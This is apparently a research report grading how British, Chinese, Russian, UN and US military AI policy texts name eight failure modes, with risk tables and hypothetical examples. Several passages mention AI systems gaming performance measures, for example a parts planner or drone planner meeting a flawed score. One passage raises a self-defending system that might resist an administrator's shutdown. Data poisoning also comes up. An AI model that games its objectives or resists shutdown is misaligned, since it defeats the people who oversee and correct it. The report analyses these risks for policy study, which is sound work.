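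On nuclear deterrence, Britain's defence ministry warns of "machine-speed escalation" but also suggests that better modelling and information could make miscalculation less likely. The American fact sheet of 2023 mentioned this benefit but not the risk. Britain's remedies are mostly diplomatic: codes of conduct, other confidence-building measures, and talks with potential adversaries. The ministry also promises to keep British nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times. This promise does not clearly cover software that informs a decision to use the weapons, which the nuclear clause in the American draft declaration did cover.

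The sentence about spirals of violence also mentions reduced human "control over" operations, which barely counts as naming loss of control, but it describes people gradually withdrawing from operations rather than a machine that does not respond to them.

The British strategy twice mentions "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. Such language is unusual for a defence ministry, and nothing like it appears in the American texts of 2020 to 2023 or NATO's summaries. A plausible explanation is that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British institute, gave the ministry feedback on parts of earlier drafts and recommended an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. The strategy also lists that institute and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among the country's strengths in AI.

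The phrase does not specify what would cause such a catastrophe. The cause could be new weapons of mass destruction, a nuclear crisis that AI makes worse, or systems that escape human control, and each would need different precautions. The ministry mainly promises to study strategic risks through wargames, scenarios and work with outside experts. The phrase therefore does not raise the grade for any of the eight failure modes.

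### The policy statement

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a UK Ministry of Defence paper, lists six challenges in adopting AI. One is unpredictability, where the paper names brittleness more clearly than the strategy does, warning that some systems may behave unpredictably "particularly in new or complex environments". Other challenges include algorithmic bias, a "responsibility gap" between machines and commanders, and the need to work out what form of human control suits each use.

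The ministry argues that human control does not always require supervising a system in real time. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. People would exercise control beforehand by setting the limits within which the system operates. The ministry accepts that operators may be unable to intervene in time, and relies on those limits being right. If an airliner enters the defended area on a flight path similar to a missile's, operators may not have time to correct a mistake in the limits.

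The challenge called "Unintended Consequences and Incentives" covers side effects on human behaviour "through enabling certain incentives", as well as effects on other systems. If software ranked units by how many training exercises they completed, for example, officers might game the measure by holding many short, useless ones. Although the challenge's name suggests goal misspecification, the policy statement does not mention that the system itself might game the measure.

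The ministry's principle on bias is also mainly about people. Its "particular concern" is discriminatory outcomes from skewed data, although the principle mentions "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability".

### The rules for engineers

JSP 936 describes technical failures in far more detail than the two texts above it. The main ones are as follows.

| Failure | Words in JSP 936 | Main remedy |
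|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | "unpredictable and opaque behaviour" | A recorded reason for choosing AI over existing technology, where the risk is major |
| Plausible errors | "credibly incorrect outputs" | Other sources of information, and expert checks on important decisions |
| Bias | "skewed data sets" | Analysis of data, algorithms and models |
| Use outside the intended conditions | "operating excursions beyond the ODD" | Tests at and beyond the boundary, and monitoring in service |
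| Learning the training data too closely | "overfitting" | Separate data for training, testing and verification |
| Deterioration after an update | "catastrophic forgetting and model drift" | Tests of both old and new behaviour |
| Failures that spread between systems | "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures" | A duty to consider them |
| Tampering with training data | "data poisoning" | Security analysis and recorded origins for all data |
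| Deceptive inputs | "misleading input" | Security analysis, with fewer openings for attack |

The "ODD" in the table is the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed a system. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define this domain, test the system across it, and then monitor whether the system stays within it. Teams must also demonstrate that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain. NATO and the Pentagon ask for tests within well-defined uses, but a system can pass all those tests and still behave dangerously when conditions change.

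The same idea applies to civilian products. If the army buys a delivery robot designed for city pavements, the team must identify the "military delta", the difference between those conditions and the ones the robot will face on operations. For a base in northern Norway, that might include snow, blackouts and an opponent who tries to confuse the robot. The team then has to test how far performance drops.

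Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model retrained on new data loses something it had learned before. For example, a sonar classifier that learns to recognise a new submarine might start missing an older type. Engineers who tested only the new skill would not notice the loss, so the rules require them to repeat the old tests as well. The American declaration covers this problem only where a system that keeps learning loses critical safety features.

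The directive uses "emergent" for both these effects of retraining and effects between systems. The second kind can arise even when every component works. Suppose one program sends trucks where it expects demand, and another estimates demand from where the trucks are. A single wrong reading could then send most of the fleet to an empty depot. The ministry requires teams to consider such failures but does not explain how to test for them. Testing would be difficult if different companies supplied the two programs.

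Under the ministry's rules, AI "must not be adopted" when the difficulty of assuring a system presents too much risk. The 2026 Pathways text had no equivalent instruction.

The higher a project's ethical risk, on a scale from minor to critical, the more senior the official who has to approve it. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. However, teams should base the rating on the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A dangerous system with good safeguards on paper may therefore get a low rating, and the most senior officials might not see it until a safeguard fails.

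### Systems that pursue the wrong objective

None of the three texts uses the terms "goal misspecification", "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", but JSP 936 comes closer to addressing the problem they describe than any of the texts graded so far.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to specific code and then to the tests that check it. In machine learning, they often can't trace it to the lowest level, because the system learns its behaviour from data. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this makes it hard to know whether a system meets its requirements. Where a requirement depends on learning, teams must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's "intent".

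Under the directive, engineers should also justify the "measures of performance" they use to optimise a design, and teams must carry out validation, which the directive sums up as asking "did we build the right thing".

Suppose the air force wants software that keeps helicopters flying by stocking spare parts, and its designers train it to fill the largest possible share of requests within a day. The software might score very well by stocking cheap bolts, which crews request constantly, while rarely stocking the gearbox whose absence grounds an aircraft for a month. JSP 936 provides two chances to catch this mistake, because somebody should have to explain why the share of requests filled is a good measure, and somebody must show that the result helps keep helicopters in the air.

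These remedies address the gap between a score and what people wanted, so goal misspecification counts as implied. It also counts as implied in the American weapons directive of 2023, though on the narrower basis of a check on targeting logic.

The protection is still limited. The directive says only that teams "should" justify their measures, and a team could do so with a sentence about industry practice. Validation would miss the problem if users judged the software by the same score. The directive also does not warn that greater capability can make the problem worse, which is a notable gap because it explicitly covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by seeking a reward that its designers have chosen. It describes autonomous systems as acting on "high-level goal-setting provided by human operators", but the unpredictability it mentions there lies in the system's individual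 actions, and it does not consider that the goals may be wrong.

### Operators, office workers and misplaced trust

The three texts do not use the term "automation bias" either. JSP 936 comes close when it warns that credible errors from generative AI "may mislead human operators into poor decision-making". This attributes the fault to the output, which might deceive even a careful reader, rather than to the operator. Grading automation bias as "implied" therefore seems safer, though a generous reader could grade it as "named".

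The remedies are better than the wording, and they go beyond the American declaration, which relied on training alone. Training should help users "calibrate their trust", which means relying on a system where it performs well and doubting it where it does not. It should include difficult cases where the crew has to fall back on other ways of working. Where AI gives an operator advice, the team should identify other sources of information to help it judge how much influence the AI has. For important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks.

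These rules do not cover most office work. JSP 936 excludes common tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the resulting material carries little risk, and a footnote makes users responsible for checking the output. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request showed the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Given automation bias, the person who asked for the text is probably not the best person to catch its mistakes. The risk rating doesn't solve this, because a low-risk briefing note can later help justify a high-risk decision.

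The UK Ministry of Defence's leaders have since encouraged staff to use AI much more. Their letter to the whole department, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), calls for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". They plan to add AI to civil servants' annual objectives and to reward experiments. Refusing to use a good tool also causes harm, and the foreword to JSP 936 lists "disuse" among the risks. But scepticism also leads analysts to check an AI summary against the original report. The letter promises training and better ways to evaluate models, but doesn't mention the danger of trusting them too much.

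The letter names none of the eight failure modes. It stresses a different failure, slow adoption, which would "cede advantage to our adversaries". It promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with implementation plans from each part of the department. This approach may soon replace the 2022 strategy as the ministry's main statement.

### The strategy and its rules compared

Three texts are graded below. The grades for the two 2022 texts are based on the passages where the ministry discusses risk, which cover threats, responsible use, testing and international security.

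| Failure mode | Strategy, 2022 | Policy statement, 2022 | JSP 936, 2024 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Implied | Implied | Implied | "applied human judgement" in the strategy; "human judgement" in the statement; "calibrate their trust" in JSP 936 |
| Unintended bias | Named | Named | Named | "bias" in all three |
| Adversarial manipulation | Named | Implied | Named | "poisoning" in the strategy and JSP 936; "secure" in the statement |
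| Brittleness | Implied | Named | Named | "robust" in the strategy; "new or complex environments" in the statement; "overfitting" in JSP 936 |
| Unintended behaviour | Named | Named | Named | "unexpected behaviours" in the strategy; "unpredictably" in the statement; "unpredictable" in JSP 936 |
| Loss of control | Named | Implied | Implied | "control over" operations in the strategy; "human control" in the others |
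| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | Implied | "measures of performance" in JSP 936 |
| Escalation | Named | Absent | Absent | "spirals of violence and escalation" in the strategy |

By this count, the engineers' rules in JSP 936 name four failure modes and the strategy names five. The rules are much more detailed, though, because the single row for brittleness covers overfitting, forgetting, drift and use outside the intended conditions. An engineer could design tests from JSP 936 but would learn little from the strategy about what to test. JSP 936 is also the only one of the three documents to address wrong objectives, probably because engineers have to turn what an officer wants into something a computer can measure.

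The British strategy treats escalation as a matter for diplomats and senior leaders, and JSP 936 doesn't instruct engineers to look for it, even though the directive covers software that suggests courses of action to commanders. Such a program might consistently recommend a higher state of alert than experienced officers would choose, because its training data came mostly from exercises that ended in war. Its engineers could check its accuracy, its security and its treatment of different groups without measuring whether its advice is too aggressive. Codes of conduct between governments wouldn't reveal the problem either.

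The language on loss of control also becomes vaguer. The ministry bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from NATO's principles. JSP 936 requires teams to halt a system that presents unacceptable risks, and to take it out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. It doesn't separately require an off switch or a test of one, though the general safety standards it invokes may.

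Britain's Ministry of Defence suggests that future systems may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference", because threats to AI change so quickly. That makes sense against hackers, but a system that defends itself also has to distinguish an attacker from an administrator who wants to shut it down. JSP 936 does not require anyone to test whether it can.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

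The British texts also cover the risk that another country may control the technology, a concern largely missing from the American ones. The 2022 strategy raises the question of where Britain needs "assured onshore access" to critical components. JSP 936 tells teams to assess whether foreign export controls on models, data or algorithms could restrict their freedom to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate AI.

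By 2026 the concern had become more pointed, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster and a fear among some policymakers that Britain is deepening its dependence on an untrustworthy ally. Most of the texts on military AI call for someone to be able to switch a system off, but the British worry is that this person may be in another country. This is a strategic risk and not one of the eight failure modes, because the system would be doing what its supplier wanted.

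The government is trying both to reduce this dependence and to increase it. In the June 2026 letter, the UK Ministry of Defence promises to avoid "vendor lock-in" in procurement and to work with Washington to get access to the most advanced American models. That September, according to Cole and Wilkinson, the prime minister announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

Foreign supply can also cause ordinary technical failures. An American company's update to a model that British analysts use might remove an ability they rely on, and they could test for this only if they knew about the update. JSP 936 requires imported AI to meet British policy and requires proof of where all training data came from. It concedes that this is harder with outside suppliers, and that the ministry may need extra capacity of its own to make up for missing evidence.

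Data from allies raises a similar problem. Under an August 2026 agreement, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. The data is valuable because it comes from a real war against a capable opponent. But JSP 936 calls for training data that matches a system's operating conditions and sensors, and footage from small drones over Ukrainian fields may be poorly suited to training a system for a naval helicopter in the Arctic.

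Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into practice. On paper, JSP 936 already makes much of the testing mandatory. Outsiders cannot see how many projects comply, because the directive lets teams plan a route to compliance and requires the yearly statements of ethical assurance to go only to a senior official inside the ministry.

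## China, Russia and the United Nations resolutions

Neither China nor Russia endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, but both have given other governments their views on military AI. In 2021 China submitted a position paper under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In April 2025 China, Russia and 29 other states replied to a UN request for views on the subject. Diplomats write such papers to influence negotiations, so the papers resemble the summit texts more than a directive like JSP 936. They are weak evidence of what either country's armed forces tell engineers and commanders, who may well discuss failures that the diplomats leave out.

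### China's two papers

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) makes proposals under eight headings. The first two and the last concern strategic risks. Under the first two, China asks countries, "especially major countries", not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. The paper names no country, but Chinese officials commonly use "hegemony" to describe American power. Under the last, China objects to "man-made barriers" in science, presumably meaning restrictions on technology exports.

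China gives less space to faults in the technology and addresses them mostly in one paragraph, which calls for secure, reliable and manageable AI and for weapons "under human control". China also wants operators to have "necessary training". None of these requests specifies what might go wrong. When China mentions weapons with "indiscriminate effects", it blames misuse and malicious use, not error.

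Two of the remedies are fairly strict. One is that states should make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". The Pentagon's advisers had hesitated over a similar rule in 2019. The other, which is absent from the REAIM text of 2026, is that states should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences.

China's 2025 reply contains neither remedy. It appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), the Secretary-General's report A/80/78, and China also published it separately as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). China still calls for human control of weapons but no longer asks that people be able to suspend them. Without that ability, an officer who orders every launch from a coastal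 missile battery, and so exercises a form of human control, might still be unable to abort a missile after recognising the target as a ferry.

The reply is also vaguer about escalation. In 2021 China warned of "escalation of conflicts" in a sentence about how countries develop and apply military AI. This only just counts as naming the failure mode, because China attributes the escalation to the pursuit of advantage rather than to anything a system does. In the 2025 reply, China asks only for efforts to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations". It adds a call for a "testing and assessment system" but does not specify what the tests should look for.

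China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, between the two papers. According to the 2025 reply, the initiative called on all countries, "especially the major Powers", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The grades below apply only to the 2021 paper and the 2025 reply, not to the initiative's full text, China's arms-control white paper or Chinese military writing.

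### Russia's reply

Russia describes the weaknesses of people more concretely than those of machines. It argues that AI can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, and their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". The inclusion of beliefs is odd, because a soldier whose conscience makes them hesitate over a doubtful target may be the last check on a faulty machine.

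Russia's reply suggests serious safeguards. It proposes limiting the types of target a system may attack, and how long, where and on what scale it operates. It also suggests realistic tests, fault tolerance, protection against unauthorised access, and "emergency termination of a combat mission at the operator's command". Several of these match requirements in the US weapons directive, but the reply doesn't list any causes of failure, whereas the directive lists twelve.

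Two details weaken Russia's safeguards. Russia would allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to intervene, so the supervisor could be a machine. It also lists giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions as one way to minimise risk, presumably because it considers software that informs an officer safer than a weapon that fires by itself. But seven other governments in the same volume worry about people trusting AI too much, and several of them are referring to this kind of software.

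China complains that its rivals seek military superiority, while Russia's complaints are mostly about diplomacy. Russia regards "responsible" use of AI as a Western concept based on "highly controversial criteria", and describes the REAIM summits as divisive. It sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions. It also objects to bringing "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into the discussion, saying these notions politicise it, although its own list of safeguards includes making systems more reliable. Russia does identify a risk from other actors, that weapons could fall into the hands of non-state groups.

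The reply mentions a concept paper on AI-based weapons that the Russian armed forces adopted in 2022. That paper may contain the technical detail the reply lacks.

| Failure mode | China, 2021 | China, 2025 | Russia, 2025 | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Absent | Absent | Absent | none |
| Unintended bias | Absent | Absent | Absent | none |
| Adversarial manipulation | Implied | Absent | Implied | "data security" in 2021; "unauthorized access" in Russia's reply |
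| Brittleness | Absent | Absent | Implied | testing in "realistic operational environments" |
| Unintended behaviour | Implied | Implied | Implied | "suspension" in 2021; "controllability" in 2025; "fault tolerance" in Russia's reply |
| Loss of control | Implied | Implied | Implied | "under human control" in both Chinese texts; "deactivate" in Russia's reply |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | Absent | Absent | none |
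| Escalation | Named | Implied | Absent | "escalation of conflicts" in 2021; "miscalculations" in 2025 |

The grades for automation bias are the most open to dispute. Both countries want trained operators, but neither asks for training on a system's limitations, the requirement that implied automation bias in the US directive. For adversarial manipulation, the phrase "data security" is a firmer basis for China's grade than its 2021 call for "security" in AI technologies, because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security.

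### The two General Assembly resolutions

China and Russia wrote their 2025 replies because of resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, it was the Assembly's first on military AI. The resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life and encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges.

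The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks already covered. The resulting report is much more useful on failure modes than a short resolution, because each government could describe the dangers in its own words.

A second resolution, 80/58, followed in December 2025 and set up informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss the report. It passed by 167 votes to five. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

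The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Israel had also voted for it. Explaining its change of position, the United States announced that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would lead towards a global governance regime. This objection is to the forum and does not indicate that Washington disagreed with other states about how AI fails.

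Russia's vote is consistent with its reply, in which it called moving discussion of military AI to other international platforms, or creating new ones, "counterproductive". Russia does support some UN work on AI, and in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) counts 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the United Nations, gives 47. The draft leaves out military uses, so it names no military failures. It was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

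The informal exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices, with non-governmental organisations taking part alongside states. The disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly's autumn session.

### What 31 governments told the United Nations

The Secretary-General's summary of the replies lists a wide range of dangers, including data poisoning, automation bias, design flaws and errors in selecting targets. But it attributes them to "States" or "several States", so a reader cannot tell how many governments raised each one. The annex reproduces all the replies that arrived by 11 April 2025, which makes a count possible. The table below uses the same standard for "named" as the other grades, and its third column adds replies that a more generous reading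 would include.

| Failure mode | States that clearly name it | With doubtful cases | The doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended bias | 21 | 21 | none |
| Escalation | 16 | 17 | China |
| Unintended behaviour | 16 | 18 | Peru, Ukraine |
| Adversarial manipulation | 8 | 10 | Indonesia, Lithuania |
| Automation bias | 7 | 7 | none |
| Loss of control | 4 | 4 | none |
| Brittleness | 2 | 4 | Netherlands, Serbia |
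| Goal misspecification | 0 | 2 | South Korea, Switzerland |

These figures cover only 31 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, and the United States is not among them. The question also influenced the answers, because governments were writing about "international peace and security", which gave them more reason to discuss escalation than training data. Some replies also borrow from earlier texts. Italy, for example, mentions unintended bias only when it summarises the US Political Declaration, so the 21 states did not all arrive at that concern independently.

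The number of governments that name escalation is still notable, because NATO's public summaries, the Pentagon's principles and the final Political Declaration all omit it. Many of these governments belong to NATO or endorsed the Declaration, yet they apparently considered the danger real enough to describe to the UN.

Several replies explain how escalation could happen. Switzerland describes a system that watches an opponent and misclassifies routine troop movements as hostile, which could prompt a pre-emptive attack. Norway worries about automated responses in cyberspace without a person in the loop. Pakistan says AI-assisted surveillance could give a government false confidence that it can destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. In Pakistan's example, the software may be working well, but its users overestimate what it has found.

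#### People who trust the machine

Seven governments name or describe automation bias: Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Secretary-General's summary attributes it to "insufficiently trained human operators", which suggests training as the remedy, as the US Declaration did.

The Swiss reply describes the problem better. In its example, a decision-support tool recommends aggressive action in a fast-moving crisis without clear reasons. The commander can follow the advice blindly or spend critical time questioning it. Training might help the commander choose, but it cannot supply the missing reasons.

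Four states name loss of control. All four describe people giving up control, and none describes a system that resists an order to stop. Ukraine, for example, warns that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could lead to "losing human control over critical military processes". Pakistan fears that warfare at "machine speed" will leave leaders too little time to manage a crisis.

#### Conditions, data and design

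Only Britain and Pakistan clearly name brittleness. Britain uses the word, and Pakistan warns that AI tested in one environment "may not perform reliably in completely different environments". The Netherlands comes close when it mentions systems poorly adapted to "context, data and military jargon". Surprisingly few governments name a failure that any army moving equipment between climates could expect. Many may have thought it too technical for a paper about peace and security.

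Singapore takes a useful approach to its national principles, which it announced in 2021. It ties each of the four to a risk:

- "responsible" addresses emergent behaviour
- "reliable" addresses errors and inaccuracies
- "robust" addresses exploitation by malicious actors
- "safe" addresses failures where safety is critical

The Pentagon and NATO mostly don't say what each principle is meant to prevent. Singapore's version is still short, but it would at least let a tester start with the right question.

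No reply clearly names goal misspecification. South Korea comes close, warning that design flaws and biases can cause "malfunctions or outputs that deviate from intended objectives". The phrase could cover a badly chosen goal if "intended objectives" means what commanders wanted. But a reconnaissance planner scored on the area its drones photograph might send them over clear desert every day and avoid a cloudy mountain pass where an enemy is moving. An engineer looking for malfunctions would find none, because the planner is meeting the objective it was given.

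The Secretary-General's summary widens the gap by defining unintended behaviour as behaviour "diverging from design parameters". The planner stays within its design parameters, so this definition excludes it.

Switzerland warns that overly permissive interpretations of the law, such as a broad definition of a lawful target, may become embedded in a system's design or training data and then cause harm at scale. The harm would come from the system faithfully following its instructions. It is doubtful whether this counts as a failure, because whoever chose the broad definition may have wanted that result.

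#### Long lists and empty ones

Pakistan names seven of the eight failure modes, more than any other state, and omits only goal misspecification. Britain and Norway each name six. The British reply is more specific about brittleness and over-confident operators than Britain's 2022 defence strategy, which only implied both.

Eight replies name no failure mode: those of Chile, China, Finland, India, Iran, Israel, New Zealand and Russia. They have little else in common. New Zealand's is short and refers mainly to existing declarations. Finland's concentrates on hostile uses of AI such as disinformation and cyber attacks. Iran objects to the word "responsible" and wants the UN to speak of "peaceful" applications instead. India lists the five principles of the framework it is developing for trustworthy defence AI, including "reliability and robustness" and "fairness", but does not describe what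 happens when a system lacks them.

Israel's reply is the most telling of the eight because Israel had already endorsed the US Political Declaration and used it as a model. The reply repeats the Declaration's measures that set up general oversight (legal reviews, senior oversight and appropriate care) but omits those that deal with particular failures (unintended bias, automation bias, testing and deactivation).

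### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are negotiating separately over the weapons that the Secretary-General's report set aside. They meet in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus. The members approved guiding principles in 2019. In its reply to the UN, Pakistan calls progress since then slow and "largely principle-based rather than focused on concrete regulations".

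Several states want a two-tier agreement, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Egypt favours this approach, as does Italy, which would like the agreement to become an additional protocol to the Convention. Russia prefers the Geneva group to every other forum but sees no need for new rules. Because the group works by consensus, Russia's objection could be enough to block them.

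This approach defines failure by its legal consequence rather than its technical cause. Mexico, for instance, would ban weapons that "cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets". The ban would apply whether the cause was skewed training data, vulnerability to enemy deception or poor performance in fog. That is sensible for a treaty, because victims' protection should not depend on which fault engineers find. But testers would have to check for all three faults, and the wording doesn't mention them.

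Mexico would also ban weapons that lack "cancellation mechanisms if an attack is found to be unwarranted". This would make such mechanisms a legal requirement instead of a recommended safeguard.

Escalation gets less attention in the talks. Pakistan agrees with assessments that the security side of AI-enabled weapons has received "insufficient and declining attention" there, and it wants the Conference on Disarmament to take up the nuclear risks. The experts' mandate allows them to develop elements of an agreement for the Convention's seventh review conference. France wanted the group to continue after 2026 under a new mandate.

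Governments have also taken the subject to the General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how the discussions expanded from Geneva to New York during 2025. That year Austria and its co-sponsors put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons, which lists dangers including the escalation of conflicts and proliferation to non-state actors. According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states voted for the draft, five voted against and eight abstained.

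The UN General Assembly adopted the final text in December 2025 as resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which affirms that international law applies to such weapons. The title of another campaign page, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, gives a similar figure for support. A majority this large can keep the issue on the agenda in New York, but it cannot overrule an objection in Geneva.

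### AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, concerns AI in the systems that governments use to command, control and communicate with their nuclear forces. It is two pages long but names six of the eight failure modes. None of the American, NATO, British or REAIM texts names more than five.

| Failure mode | Grade | Words that decide it |
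|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Named | "automation biases" |
| Unintended bias | Named | biases "impacting training data" |
| Adversarial manipulation | Named | "exploitation or intrusion" |
| Brittleness | Absent | none |
| Unintended behaviour | Named | "malfunction" |
| Loss of control | Named | "could reduce human control and oversight" |
| Goal misspecification | Absent | none |
| Escalation | Named | "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons" |

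The resolution also mentions hallucinations and warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to respond. Together, these problems could plausibly lead to disaster if a leader receives a false output and has only minutes to check it.

The grade for automation bias is generous, because the resolution refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design", which treats the problem as a fault in the system rather than in the person who reads its output.

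The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. As RSIS noted, all the nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution or abstained. States without nuclear weapons could list the dangers freely because they had no systems of their own to defend, but for the same reason their list may have little effect on the people who run such systems.

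### What China and the United States have agreed

Resolution 80/23 takes note of an earlier promise by two of those states. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States, the two largest military powers, both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China did not endorse the REAIM texts of 2024 and 2026.

The Chinese-American promise covers less than a French and British one that the resolution also cites. The French and British promise has the same wording as the nuclear clause in the draft US Declaration, so it also covers actions that inform the decision. Suppose early-warning software mistakes sunlight reflecting off high clouds for a missile launch. The president sees its warning that warheads will land in 12 minutes and orders a strike in return. This satisfies the Chinese-American wording, because a human made the decision. The French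 and British wording would at least require human involvement in checking the warning. Neither wording mentions automation bias, though it could reduce human control to a formality in this case.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in November 2026. China's account of the meeting calls for keeping AI "always under human control". The phrase is broad enough to cover both civilian and military AI, and it is close to the wording China used for weapons in 2021 and 2025. It does not specify what people must be able to do to have control.

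The American account is more specific about armed forces. Bessent described an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a machine's suggestion after a two-second glance is involved in the decision. Without an agreed text, the two governments have no shared wording to settle whether that would be enough.

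## The American military AI strategy and presidential memorandum of 2026

In 2026 the US government changed its military AI policy at home with two orders. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which also covers the intelligence agencies. Both tell officials to adopt AI faster, but NSPM-11 says much more about what can go wrong with it.

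### What the January strategy treats as failure

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race. The strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models.

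The main failure this strategy guards against is delay. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly the projects deploy AI, and new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth expects some efforts to go badly and wants an approach in which "failure accelerates learning". That makes sense for a drone that crashes on a test range, because the failure is obvious, but a planning agent that gives a headquarters slightly bad advice may never fail visibly enough for anyone to learn from it.

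The 30-day target also leaves little time to check, as Britain's JSP 936 requires, whether a new model has lost an ability the old one had. The strategy applies it both to programs that summarise emails, for which a month may be plenty, and to agents that help choose targets, for which a month seems short.

Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Usage is a risky measure of success because a system that always gives confident answers may well be more popular than one that warns users when an answer is uncertain.

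Besides delay, Hegseth objects to models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and orders benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. Such tuning would be a company's deliberate choice, not unintended bias, but a good benchmark might also detect a slant that nobody intended. For example, a model might repeat one country's account of a border dispute because most of its training text came from that country. Unintended bias therefore barely qualifies as implied.

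The last obstacle is companies' limits on how their models are used. Hegseth wants models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. But a model may be unsuited to a lawful use. For example, the navy could lawfully ask a chatbot trained mostly on text to interpret sonar recordings, and would probably get poor results. The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them. These principles are compatible with the new contract wording, because a contract can permit far more than commanders authorise. But a company's limits sometimes reflect what it knows about its model's weaknesses, and the strategy treats them only as an obstacle.

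### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

In one sentence, Hegseth comes close to admitting that AI systems may misbehave. He writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment.

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want it to. If Hegseth means the word in this sense, he is telling the department to field systems that may sometimes do things nobody wanted, because he thinks waiting for better ones would be worse.

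The word can also refer to the training a company uses to give a model its values, including which requests it refuses. This reading fits poorly because Hegseth attacks some of that training later in the strategy and is unlikely to describe too little of it as a risk.

Third, Hegseth may have meant agreement within the bureaucracy, in which case a project should go ahead before every office and policy is in line. The surrounding text gives this reading some support. The sentence comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. Elsewhere Hegseth describes his order as "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and he uses the same verb when he says existing guidance should match the new directives. He also complains about "equities", Washington's word for the stake each office has in a decision.

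Still, the technical meaning of "alignment" seems somewhat more likely, because it is a standard term in AI and an official who meant coordination could have used a plainer word. The text doesn't settle it. The strategy names unintended behaviour if the technical reading is right, but none of the eight failure modes if Hegseth meant coordination.

The technical meaning would also bring the strategy close to naming goal misspecification, since a system with the wrong goal is clearly misaligned. But a tester could not learn from two undefined words that a system can meet its objective and still do harm, so the grade for goal misspecification remains "absent".

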